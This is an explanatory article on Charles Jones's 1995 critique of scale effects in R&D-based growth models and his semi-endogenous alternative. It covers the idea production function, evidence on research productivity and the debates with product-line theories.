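# Charles Jones's 1995 growth model and his critique of scale effects

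## Background: ideas, growth and the prediction that larger economies grow faster

Charles I. Jones is an economist at Stanford University who studies long-run economic growth. In 1995 he published two papers on the leading growth theories of the time, in which growth comes from research that firms pay for. One paper compared the theories' predictions with the growth record of the United States and other rich countries. The other changed one equation in those theories and worked out the consequences. Both papers are about scale effects, the ways an economy's size, and above all its number of researchers, affects how rich it is or how fast it grows. Economists who forecast how artificial intelligence will affect growth often start from the equation that Jones changed.

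### What growth theory tries to explain

Sustained growth is recent. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) recounts that incomes in Sweden and Britain rose and fell with almost no upward trend between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, even though the printing press and Newton's laws of motion appeared in that period. By contrast, Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts output per person in the United States at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold increase. That is close to 2 percent a year, a rate at which income doubles about every 35 years. Growth theory has to explain both why this rise happened and why it was so steady.

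Robert Solow's 1956 model, still the standard classroom account in the early 1980s, did not explain the main cause of growth. In the model, each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so investment alone eventually stops raising income per person. Lasting growth has to come from better technology, which Solow assumed improves at a rate that nothing else in the model affects.

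Economists usually measure technology in this sense by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined amount of capital and labour used. If a country produces 2 percent more this year than last with the same machines and hours of work, its TFP has risen by 2 percent.

Between 1990 and 1992, three works explained new technology within growth theory, as the product of research that people undertake for profit. They were Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), a 1991 book by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and a 1992 article by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Romer's inventors add new kinds of equipment to the existing ones, whereas in Aghion and Howitt's model a better product drives the old one off the market, and the new leader earns profits until somebody improves on it.

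The difference matters for some questions, such as whether a free market does enough research. It does too little in Romer's model but may do too little or too much in Aghion and Howitt's, because part of what a successful innovator earns is profit taken from the firm it displaced. The difference does not affect the link between the size of an economy and its growth. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, reduced all three theories to the same pair of equations, one for output and one for new ideas.

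### Why ideas bring increasing returns

A good is nonrival if any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Romer's example is the design of a computer hard disk. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte drive. It then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer printed "2 trillion megabytes", evidently meaning bytes, but the ratios are the same.) To double its output, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers. It does not need a second design, because both factories can use the first.

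Now suppose the firm had put 20,000 hours into the design and developed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory and workers could make. With two factories, 200 workers and the better design, it would produce 6 million megabytes a year. Doubling every input, including engineering time, would triple the firm's output.

The general argument has the same two steps. Write output as F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X stands for the rival inputs, capital and labour. Copying the factory gives

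F(A, 2X) = 2·F(A, X),

so doubling capital and labour doubles output. As long as better ideas are worth anything at all, doubling the ideas too must give more than that:

F(2A, 2X) > 2·F(A, X).

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It holds even if the product is expensive to make or requires skilled workers, because skilled people are rival inputs and already count in X. Romer uses rivalry to separate skills from designs. Teaching addition to a second person costs as much as teaching it to the first, while copying a design costs very little compared with creating it.

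Income per person depends on the amount of capital per worker but on the total stock of ideas, because ideas are nonrival and don't have to be divided among the people who use them. One computer makes one worker more productive, so a thousand workers need a thousand computers, whereas one new idea can make any number of people more productive. Jones (2024) uses this contrast to sum up the whole theory in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*.

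As a result, perfect competition no longer works. If a firm pays capital and labour what each adds to output at the margin, those payments use up all its revenue and leave nothing for whoever designed the drive. In Romer's model, a patent lets its holder charge more than the cost of production, and the prospect of that markup makes research worth paying for.

### From the number of researchers to the growth rate

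Jones (1998), in *Growth*, strips the three theories down to a model without capital, patents or prices. If output also rises one for one with the stock of ideas, the model has two equations:

Y = A·L_Y

dA/dt = δ·L_A·A

Y is output, A is the stock of ideas, L_Y is the number of workers who make goods, and L_A is the number of researchers. dA/dt is the number of new ideas per year, and δ is a constant for how good people are at research. A fixed share s of the workforce L does research, so L_A = s·L and L_Y = (1 − s)·L. Since the model has no capital, TFP is output per goods-producing worker, which is A.

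The equation for dA/dt is Romer's idea production function, which relates new ideas per year to the number of researchers, L_A, and the existing stock of ideas, A. More researchers find more ideas, and researchers learn from what others have already found. Romer compares an engineer working today with one who had the same years of schooling a century earlier. Today's engineer gets more done because of a hundred years of solved design problems. Patents do not prevent this learning. The owner of a patent on a widget can stop others from making widgets, but cannot stop them from reading the patent and learning something that helps them design a different product.

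Dividing both sides by A turns the number of new ideas into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ·L_A = δ·s·L

The stock of ideas no longer appears on the right-hand side. Output per person is Y/L = (1 − s)·A, and because s is fixed, it grows at the same rate as A. The growth rate of output per person is therefore proportional to the number of researchers. If 100,000 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, 200,000 produce 4 percent, and output per person doubles in about 17 years instead of 35.

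A good deal hangs on the way A enters the idea production function. Suppose the stock is 1 million ideas and 100,000 researchers add 20,000 a year, or one new idea for every five researchers. That is 2 percent growth. By the time the stock has reached 2 million, the same 100,000 people must find 40,000 ideas a year to keep growth at 2 percent, so each of them has to be twice as productive as before. Had they gone on finding 20,000 a year, growth would have halved. The model delivers constant growth only because it makes each researcher's output of ideas rise exactly in step with the stock. (In the notation of Jones's later work, the exponent φ on A equals 1.)

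Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose this functional form partly because it kept the algebra simple, and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out. He thought that whether they would run out was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not settle.

### What follows for subsidies and for population

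Suppose an economy has 10 million workers, 1 percent of them do research, and those 100,000 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year. If a government subsidy raises the share to 1.5 percent, the economy has 150,000 researchers and grows at 3 percent a year for as long as the subsidy lasts. Output first falls by about half a percent because 50,000 people stop making goods, but faster growth makes up that loss in about six months. Income per person is about 64 percent higher after 50 years than it would have been without the subsidy, and about 2.7 times as high after a century. Romer also concludes from his full model that subsidizing research employment raises the long-run growth rate.

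Economists found this exciting because the research subsidy has a growth effect, a permanent change in the growth rate, so the gain compounds without limit. In Solow's model, a policy that raises investment has only a level effect, meaning that it moves income to a higher path but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Income might end up 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and a century later it would still be 10 percent higher. Over a few years the two effects are hard to tell apart, because an economy has to grow faster than usual while it moves up to a higher path.

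The growth rate is δ·s·L, so a larger population (L) raises it just as a subsidy that increases the research share (s) does. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year while the share in research stays constant, the number of researchers doubles about every 70 years, and so does the growth rate. An economy that starts at 2 percent growth reaches 4 percent after 70 years and 8 percent after 140. Jones calls this pattern, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, explosive.

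None of the three original theories shows this behaviour, because all of them hold the size of the workforce constant. In Romer's model, growth depends on the total stock of human capital, meaning education and training. He denied that a large population is enough by itself, so a populous country with few educated people need not grow fast. This is a fair defence against crude comparisons between countries, but it fails when the number of trained researchers keeps rising. Romer recognised that human capital had risen over time, but he held it fixed largely for technical reasons.

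The same arithmetic applies to trade. If two equally large economies integrate and their researchers don't duplicate one another's work, each economy can draw on twice as many researchers and growth doubles. Romer therefore concluded that joining world markets raises a country's growth rate. The term "scale effect" is still in use. After winning a share of the 2025 Nobel prize, Howitt told Reuters that the new American tariffs would discourage innovation by reducing "what we call the scale effect" (Dawn, *Trio win Nobel economics prize for work on innovation, growth*, 2025).

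In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) distinguishes between strong and weak scale effects. Under a strong scale effect, having more researchers raises the growth rate of income per person. Under a weak one, it raises the level of income per person but not its long-run growth rate. If the number of researchers doubles permanently, a strong scale effect permanently doubles the growth rate. With a weak scale effect, growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, with income on a higher path.

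The weak version is hard to reject if ideas are nonrival, because more people find more ideas and everyone can use all of them. Jones traces this argument to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that an ingenious person is more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400. The strong version also requires research to get easier in exact proportion to what people have already discovered. Romer, Grossman and Helpman, and Aghion and Howitt all made that assumption in some form, so their models all predict that growth accelerates when the number of researchers rises, a prediction Jones tested in 1995.

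## The evidence that more researchers did not bring faster growth

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones tested the models with an argument in four steps:

1. The models imply that a lasting rise in some variable X, such as the number of researchers, causes a lasting rise in the growth rate.
2. The growth rate shows no lasting rise.
3. X has risen a great deal.
4. Nothing else has changed in a way that would cancel the effect of X.

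If steps 2, 3 and 4 are all true, the models are false. Jones's data mostly concern growth and the number of researchers. The later dispute is mostly about step 4, because a defender of the models can accept all his figures and still argue that something kept growth down while research expanded.

### Growth stayed level while research expanded

Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who knows US income per person for every year since 1880. Constant growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the economist fits a line to those figures and extends it to 1987. The forecast for 1987 is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987. From 1950 to 1987, a period that leaves out the Depression and the war, it averaged 1.91 percent.

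The pattern is less clear in other rich countries. Japan, Germany, Italy and a few others grew much faster after the Second World War than before 1929. Jones attributed this to reconstruction, since replacing a bombed factory adds a lot of output, and growth gradually slowed as the rebuilding ended. Of the fourteen other countries he examined, none had a statistically significant upward trend in growth between 1950 and 1988, and five had a significant downward trend.

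Over the same decades, the number of scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) in the United States grew from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it grew from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Jones compared these numbers with TFP growth, which Romer's equation ties to the number of researchers in every year, not just in the long run. TFP growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

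Jones ran a similar test on older models, in which growth depends on the share of income that a country invests. In four large economies, investment in machinery and other equipment rose from just over 4 percent of GDP to more than 7 percent after 1950, but growth did not rise. He also estimated that a lasting increase in investment speeds up growth for at most eight to ten years.

His estimates are imprecise. Annual growth varies so much that the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in average US growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, so the data can't rule out a doubling of the underlying growth rate. But a fivefold rise in researchers should have raised growth fivefold. Growth that started at 2 percent in 1950 and rose in step with the number of researchers would have reached 10 percent by the late 1980s and averaged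 about 5 percent over the period. That average is about three percentage points above the pre-1929 rate, an increase well outside the interval.

Another worry is that ideas cross borders. A Japanese engineer can learn from an American invention, so the number of researchers in Japan may be the wrong thing to compare with Japanese growth. Jones responded by treating France, Germany, Japan and the United States as a single economy. The number of researchers rose strongly in all four countries, and therefore in total, and adding more countries seems unlikely to reverse that.

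A headcount is a crude measure of research. If statisticians missed much informal tinkering in 1950, the true increase was less than fivefold. But according to *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a 2024 working paper from the US Census Bureau, the use of equipment and other non-labour inputs in R&D has grown much faster than the R&D workforce, so a headcount understates the growth of research. Jones found a similar pattern when he used inflation-adjusted R&D spending.

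### Could more products have absorbed the extra researchers?

Whatever cancelled the effect of more researchers would have to be large and keep growing. The obvious candidates, schooling, openness to trade and investment, don't explain it, because all three changed in ways that should have raised growth. An unexplained decline in productivity that accelerated every year at just the rate needed would reconcile the models with the evidence, but Jones found this explanation unattractive.

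Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, offered a better possible explanation. He took it from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote in 1935 that inventors often solve the same problem in several different ways at about the same time. Gilfillan had found 20 devices that did the job of the linkage guiding the piston rod in James Watt's steam engine, and 18 radically different methods of contraception. A larger market makes it worth inventing a 19th method. People gain from the extra choice, but improving 19 methods by 2 percent a year takes more researchers than improving 18 at the same rate. The number of researchers can therefore grow without any one method improving faster.

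Suppose an economy has 100,000 researchers and 1,000 product lines, and the 100 researchers on each line improve it by 2 percent a year. The population then doubles, and so does the number of researchers. If the number of product lines doubles too, each line still has 100 researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year. In symbols, if B is the number of lines and researchers are spread evenly over them, the quality of each line grows at the rate

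δ·s·L/B

where s is again the share of the workforce L that does research. When B is proportional to L, the size of the workforce cancels out and growth depends only on s.

Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others built models on this idea, in which research subsidies keep their growth effect. (Young's own model is an exception. In his case, a subsidy proportional to research spending attracts more product lines, which use up the money, so consumers get more variety and no extra long-run growth.)

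Jones answered in a short paper for the January 1999 meeting of the American Economic Association. He let the number of product lines depend on population as B = L^β, which makes the growth rate within each line δ·s·L^(1−β). The scale effect disappears only if β is exactly 1. If β is 0.5 and the population quadruples, the number of lines doubles, so each line has twice as many researchers and improves twice as fast. Growth keeps accelerating, as it did in the original models. If β is 1.5, the same quadrupling produces eight times as many lines and leaves half as many researchers on each. Improvement within lines falls towards zero, and the remaining growth comes from new varieties, at a rate proportional to population growth. Even when β is 1, research within each line must also get easier in exact proportion to past discoveries, as Romer had assumed for the whole economy.

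This objection is strong against the models as theories of the very long run, but weaker as a reading of fifty years of data. If β is 0.9, doubling the population adds only 7 percent to the researchers on each product line, and nobody could detect the resulting change in growth. One reason to expect β to be near 1 is that a population twice as large contains twice as many people who might start a new product. Jones accepted that nobody could say which class of models fitted best without estimating the exponents.

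### Ha and Howitt's test

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, compared the product-line theory with Jones's semi-endogenous growth theory. In Jones's theory, discoveries get harder to make, so steady growth in technology requires steady growth in the number of researchers. In the product-line theory, steady growth requires only that research receive a constant share of the economy's resources. Ha and Howitt asked which condition had held in the United States between about 1950 and 2000, when TFP growth had no trend.

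The growth rate of the number of researchers fell by more than two-thirds over the period, in the United States and in the five largest rich economies combined. On Jones's account, TFP growth should eventually have fallen as well. R&D spending, by contrast, stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of US GDP every year from 1957 to 2000, as the product-line theory requires.

Ha and Howitt then ran two statistical tests. The first checked for cointegration, a stable relation between two series that both drift upward. They found one between R&D spending and GDP but not between research and productivity, where Jones's theory requires one. For the second, they fitted each model to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used it to forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous model's errors were about twice as large on average (8.51 against 4.35), because it kept forecasting a slowdown while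 productivity growth was picking up.

The result depends on how research is measured. Researchers as a share of US workers rose each year by about 1.3 percent of the average share, a large increase over half a century. If growth depends on that share, the product-line theory also predicts an acceleration that did not happen. Ha and Howitt get a flat series by using R&D spending as a share of GDP, but only if they include defence and space research, which boomed in the 1950s and early 1960s. Civilian R&D alone rose significantly as a share of GDP. By their rough estimate, the growth rate of the number of civilian researchers had no significant downward trend, which is closer to what Jones's theory requires.

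Ha and Howitt acknowledge this, but they defend the broad measure, arguing that much of the computer and aircraft industries came out of military research. Their forecasting result also still holds with civilian data. They don't consider the cointegration tests decisive, because long lags between research and its effects could hide the relation that Jones's theory implies. Their evidence therefore favours the product-line theory, but less strongly than the forecast errors suggest.

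### Research within product lines

National totals cannot show whether each product line has more researchers than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues instead calculated research productivity for particular products, dividing the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers. If the product-line theory is right, research productivity should be constant within a line even when the national figure falls.

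Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Sustaining that growth now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The 2017 working-paper version explains how Bloom and colleagues arrived at this number. They added up the R&D spending of some 40 chip makers and equipment suppliers and divided it by the pay of college graduates to find how many researchers the money could have hired. Because they took growth in chip density as constant, an 18-fold rise in researchers meant an 18-fold fall in research productivity. But a company such as Samsung does research on many things besides processors. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's R&D suggested by its semiconductor patents, the fall was eightfold.

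They found similar declines in research productivity in agriculture and medicine. Research to improve corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept rising at roughly the same rate. In 1985 each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. But research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell, and for cotton it rose slightly if research on pests and weeds is included.

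Bloom and colleagues also followed listed companies, because a defender of the product-line theory could argue that each firm is its own product line and that an industry's research grows because more firms join it. In 469 firms over three decades, research effort per firm nearly quadrupled and research productivity, with sales growth as the measure of new ideas, fell by a factor of nine. About 12 percent of the firms went against the trend. Sales are a poor measure of ideas. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but the declines remain large when shrinking firms are included.

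Since the 1930s, research effort in the US economy as a whole has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant. These totals also address a different defence, that old products stop improving but people keep inventing new ones, from steam power to the semiconductor. If all growth came from new products, the total number of researchers would be the right measure of research effort, and that number has multiplied without raising growth.

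Bloom and colleagues do not rule out one possibility, that all the additional research has gone into improving existing products while a constant number of people invent new ones and are as productive as ever. They consider it unlikely because no existing growth model explains why that number would stay constant as the population grows.

Nearly all of the 41-fold economy-wide decline in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, because TFP growth has fallen by less than half since the 1930s. Anything that raises research spending without raising growth will count as a fall in research productivity, even if discoveries have not become harder. Companies might, for instance, be spending more on research to protect their market position. The case studies are better evidence, because chip density and crop yields are closer to what the researchers were trying to improve.

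The years after 2000 are also relevant to the comparison with Ha and Howitt, whose data end during a period of strong productivity growth. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research may have contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown that followed. If it did, the slowdown that the semi-endogenous model predicted too early eventually came.

### Are ideas really harder to find?

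Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, split research productivity into how many ideas research yields and how much growth those ideas yield. They linked patents to nearly all private employers in the United States from 1977 to 2021. In aggregate, R&D tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same gap that Jones found.

But patents per dollar of R&D rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its R&D by 10 percent later got about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8 percent more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken either. The part of growth that patents do not explain declined, especially after 2002. The disagreement with Bloom and colleagues is partly about which firms to look at, since patents per R&D dollar did fall among listed companies, whose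 share of all patents has shrunk.

More of the disagreement is about what counts as an idea. Fort and colleagues count patents, and they note that other kinds of ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting scarcer. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a given percentage, and say that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Both papers' measurements could be right if researchers produce more patents per dollar every year while each patent adds a smaller percentage to a larger economy.

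The finding reopens step 4 of Jones's argument. If research works as well as ever, something else must be holding growth down, and Fort and colleagues mention regulation, market structure and weaker spillovers from one firm's ideas to another's productivity. For the original models to hold, though, this drag on growth must have increased about as fast as research has since 1950, and Fort and colleagues' evidence for it is mostly from this century.

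*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, points to one such drag. R&D raised a firm's own productivity by more than it used to, but its results went out of date sooner, and technological rivalry between firms increased sharply. If a firm's new product mainly displaces a competitor's, research can be profitable for the firm but add little to the economy. This would make falling research productivity weaker evidence that ideas are getting scarcer, but it would not restore the prediction that more researchers mean faster growth.

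The average researcher may also have become less talented. As Fort and colleagues summarise it, a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu shows that average research productivity falls as more workers of differing ability choose research over production. Later recruits are less suited to research, so a headcount exaggerates its growth. Bloom and colleagues partly allow for this by weighting researchers by pay, so that a less talented recruit on a lower salary counts for less. The main difference between Ekerdt and Wu's explanation and Jones's is that the decline they describe is temporary. It ends once the share of workers going into research stops rising, whereas in Jones's explanation discoveries would keep getting harder as more are made.

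## Jones's model: harder discoveries and growth tied to the number of researchers

If each percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last, the number of researchers can multiply without growth speeding up. Jones built a model on this idea in the second of his 1995 papers, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. He kept most of Romer's model but changed the idea production function. According to his summary on his web page, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, growth in the model still comes from research, but its long-run rate depends only on quantities that economists usually treat as given, including the population growth rate.

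### The idea production function

Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ·L_A^λ·A^φ

where A is again the stock of ideas, L_A the number of researchers and δ a constant. Romer's equation is the case in which λ and φ both equal 1.

The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect the making of new ones. Take again an economy in which 100,000 researchers add 20,000 ideas a year to a stock of 1 million, which is 2 percent growth. Once the stock has reached 2 million, what the same researchers can do depends on φ (here with λ equal to 1):

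| φ | New ideas a year | Growth rate | Researchers needed for 2 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 2% | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 28,300 | 1.4% | 141,000 |
| 0 | 20,000 | 1% | 200,000 |
| −2 | 5,000 | 0.25% | 800,000 |

Past ideas can help researchers find new ones, as Romer assumed, but people also find the easiest ideas first, which leaves harder ones. Jones compares this second effect to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish. The parameter φ measures the net effect of past ideas on discovery. It is above 0 when they help on balance and below 0 when they make new ideas harder to find.

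When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries make researchers more productive, but not by enough to keep growth from slowing. At 0.5, doubling the stock of ideas raises the researchers' output from 20,000 ideas a year to 28,300. Because output rises by less than the stock, growth falls to 1.4 percent. "Harder discoveries" in this theory means only that φ is below 1, so each percentage gain in the stock takes more research, even if each single idea takes less.

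The other exponent, λ, reflects how much researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, there is no duplication, and twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they find only 41 percent more.

Using data from Bloom and colleagues and assuming λ is 1, Jones estimates φ at about −2 for the US economy as a whole. The same method gives about 0.8 for Moore's Law and −5 or −6 for corn and soybeans. All are below 1, as the theory requires, but they imply very different long-run growth rates.

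### The long-run growth rate

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology:

(dA/dt)/A = δ·L_A^λ / A^(1−φ)

Call this rate g. On a balanced growth path, where every quantity in the model grows at a constant rate, g doesn't change, so the fraction on the right can't change either. Its top and bottom must grow at the same rate. If a fixed share of the workforce does research, the number of researchers grows at the population's rate, n, and the top of the fraction grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)·g. Therefore

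λn = (1−φ)·g

g = λn/(1−φ)

Output per person is proportional to A, as before, so it also grows at rate g. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1 percent a year, φ = 0.5 gives long-run growth of 2 percent and φ = −2 gives 0.33 percent. The formula applies only when φ is below 1, so it doesn't cover Romer's case.

The economy moves towards this rate from either side. If technology grows faster than g, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top, so growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than g, growth picks up.

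With a constant number of researchers, discoveries would continue but growth would slow towards zero. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the population stops growing when technology is improving by 2 percent a year. After a century, technology would be four times as good but improving by only 1 percent a year.

Economists call Jones's theory semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but population growth sets its long-run rate. Romer's version is called "fully endogenous". In a lecture note, *Robustness issues and scale effects*, Groth (2016) warns that the second term sounds deeper than it is, since the two versions differ only in the value of one parameter.

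Economists had linked income growth to population growth in this way before Jones. He credits Edmund Phelps (1966) and William Nordhaus (1969), who derived the result explicitly, although Nordhaus called it "peculiar". Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model of learning by doing contains a similar result, and Kenneth Judd's 1985 work is part of the same line of research. Samuel Kortum (1997) and Paul Segerstrom (1998) later reached the same conclusion in different ways. In Kortum's model, researchers draw ideas at random from a probability distribution, and in Segerstrom's, each further improvement to a product is harder to make.

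### What a research subsidy does

The research share, s, does not appear in the formula for g. A subsidy that moves more people into research therefore can't change the long-run growth rate. It does change the level of technology, and the growth equation, rearranged, shows by how much:

A = (δ·L_A^λ/g)^(1/(1−φ))

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies A by 2^(λ/(1−φ)) in the long run. With λ = 1, A grows by a factor of 4 if φ is 0.5 and by a factor of 1.26 if φ is −2.

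If the research share doubles in an economy with φ = 0.5 and population growth of 1 percent, growth in technology jumps from 2 to 4 percent. Because the stock of ideas then rises faster than before, each further percentage gain takes more work, and growth drifts back down to 3 percent after about 41 years and 2.5 percent after a century. If φ is −2, growth jumps from 0.33 to 0.67 percent and drifts back at the same pace, but the gains are much smaller: the level of technology is 12 percent higher after 50 years than it would otherwise have been, and 18 percent higher after a century.

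Many economists disliked this result because it seems to make policy ineffective, and one aim of the product-line models was to restore a role for policy. But policy can still have a very large effect on the level of technology. When φ is 0.5, doubling the research share makes technology 20 percent better after ten years, 94 percent better after 50 years and 2.7 times as good after a century. In Romer's model with a constant workforce, where the same change would permanently raise growth from 2 to 4 percent, the corresponding gains are 22 percent, 172 percent and a factor of 7.4.

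How long the boost lasts depends on φ and on how fast the number of researchers grows. Jones considers an economy whose technology grows by 1 percent a year in the long run but currently by 2 percent. Growth gets halfway back in about 14 years if φ is −2 and in about 200 years if φ is 0.8. (Because he fixes long-run growth at 1 percent, the economy with the lower φ must also have a faster-growing research workforce.)

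If φ were just below 1, the dispute with Romer would matter little in practice. Jones conceded in 2004 that the evidence did not necessarily rule out a value of 0.95, and that a model with this value would behave much like one with φ = 1. Groth tentatively thinks that Romer's model is usually a good approximation only if φ is closer to 1 than the evidence warrants. The later estimate of −2 for the US economy is far below 1.

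The rule that policy can't affect long-run growth also has exceptions. Population growth depends on how many children people choose to have, and policy can influence that choice, though not always in the expected direction. A research subsidy might draw people into research and lead them to have fewer children, which would lower long-run growth even if the subsidy was worthwhile. Guido Cozzi showed in 1997 that subsidies could also raise long-run growth by steering research into fields where past discoveries help future ones more.

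### Do markets do too little research?

Even if policy can't change long-run growth, a country may be doing too little research and be poorer than it needs to be. In his 2004 chapter *Growth and Ideas*, Jones compared the amount of research that profit-seeking firms pay for with the amount that would be best for people in the model. The two differ for three reasons:

- **Uncaptured benefits.** An inventor with a patent earns less than the invention is worth to its users, so firms do too little research.
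- **Effects on later research.** If φ is above 0, a discovery also helps future researchers, who don't pay for it. This too makes research fall short. If φ is below 0, each discovery makes later ones harder, and firms ignore that cost.
- **Duplication.** If λ is below 1, part of what an extra researcher finds is something others would have found anyway. The firm pays for it all the same, which leads to too much research.

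Theory alone doesn't establish which effect is largest, but the evidence suggests that there is too little research. In *Measuring The Social Return To R&D* (1998), Jones and Williams conservatively estimated that the best level of R&D investment is at least two to four times the actual level. In a later paper, they also accounted for the profits that innovators take from the firms they displace, which also encourage too much research. Their model still had too little research unless duplication was extremely strong and interest rates were very high.

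### Why growth was steady while the research share rose

The data that Jones used against Romer also seem to fit poorly with his own model. Between 1950 and 1993, the share of American workers doing research tripled, from about 0.25 percent to more than 0.75 percent. In Jones's model, a rise in this share speeds up growth temporarily, but US growth showed no obvious acceleration or later slowdown.

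Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, answered that the share of workers doing research had kept rising, and that each increase temporarily raised growth as the effects of earlier ones faded. Repeated increases can hold growth steady for decades at a rate well above the long-run rate. He called this a constant growth path, to distinguish it from a balanced growth path, which can last forever. A constant growth path has to end, because no more than 100 percent of workers can do research.

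Jones divided the growth in US output per hour from 1950 to 1993, which averaged 2 percent a year, into its sources. Average schooling rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years, and he assumed, based on wage studies, that each extra year makes a worker 7 percent more productive. The rise in schooling therefore explains about 0.6 percentage points of annual growth. He attributed nearly all of the rest to new ideas from researchers in five rich countries. The number of these researchers grew by 4.8 percent a year, with 3.6 points coming from a rising share of workers doing research and 1.2 points from growth in total employment. He divided the contribution of ideas between these two causes in the same proportion.

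In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones made a rougher calculation for GDP per person since the 1950s. He added the entry of women into paid work and the better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. The two calculations give similar results, in percentage points of growth a year:

| Source of growth | Output per hour, 1950–1993 | GDP per person since the 1950s |
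|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Rising research share | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Better use of talent | – | 0.3 |
| More people in work | – | 0.2 |
| Capital and other changes | 0.08 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the earlier calculation, schooling accounts for about 30 percent of growth since 1950, the rising research share for about 50 percent, and population for 10 to 20 percent. Most growth in that period therefore came from schooling and the research share, even though population is the source of all long-run growth in the theory.

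These calculations show that the model can fit the record, but they don't test it. Jones credits ideas with whatever growth the other sources leave unexplained, and he takes the steady rise in schooling and research as given. Population's share of growth also depends on the exponent λ/(1−φ), which converts growth in researchers into growth in technology. In an alternative version of the 2002 calculation, his plausible values for this exponent ranged from 0.05 to 0.33, which put population's share between 3 and 20 percent.

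If the account is right, growth will eventually slow a great deal, because only the 0.3 points from population growth will remain once schooling, the research share and the other sources level off. Schooling has already flattened among recent generations of Americans. US research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018. In the rich countries plus China and Russia, its combined growth slowed only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent.

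The model doesn't predict when the slowdown will come, which could be a long way off. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. Jones estimates that economic development in China, India and elsewhere could multiply the number of researchers by three to seven, and that this might add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century.

### Population as the source of growth

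Because ideas cross borders, the n in Jones's formula is the growth rate of the combined population of all the countries that produce new ideas. The theory is therefore not contradicted by the slow income growth of many of the countries with the fastest population growth, which are in Africa. Nor does the formula imply anything about whether a single country would gain from having more children.

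A fairer test would compare places that could not share ideas. Jones describes such a test, which Michael Kremer proposed in 1993. When the last ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. By about 1500, these places ranked in the same order by technology as they had by population when they were separated, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This fits a weak scale effect, but there are only five cases, and they differed in much besides population. Modern studies that allow for trade and the quality of institutions also tend to find that larger economies are richer. In one, a 10 percent larger workforce is associated with about 2 percent higher output per worker. Other estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect exists.

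A more theoretical objection is that Jones replaced Romer's special assumption, that φ is exactly 1, with another, that population grows at a constant percentage rate forever. Jones accepts that every model of steady exponential growth needs some quantity that grows in exact proportion to its own size, and he thinks population is the least objectionable choice. Twice as many families, behaving as before, have twice as many children, but nobody has given a comparable reason why twice as many ideas should lead to twice as many new ones. Better training can't easily replace larger numbers of researchers either, since an extra year of education raises a researcher's productivity by a limited amount and people can't keep extending their studies indefinitely. Groth (2004), in *Innovation and Growth*, likewise concluded that models of innovation whose results don't depend on an exact parameter value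 tend to tie long-run growth to population growth.

I find it plausible that births are proportional to population, but that doesn't mean population growth will stay positive.

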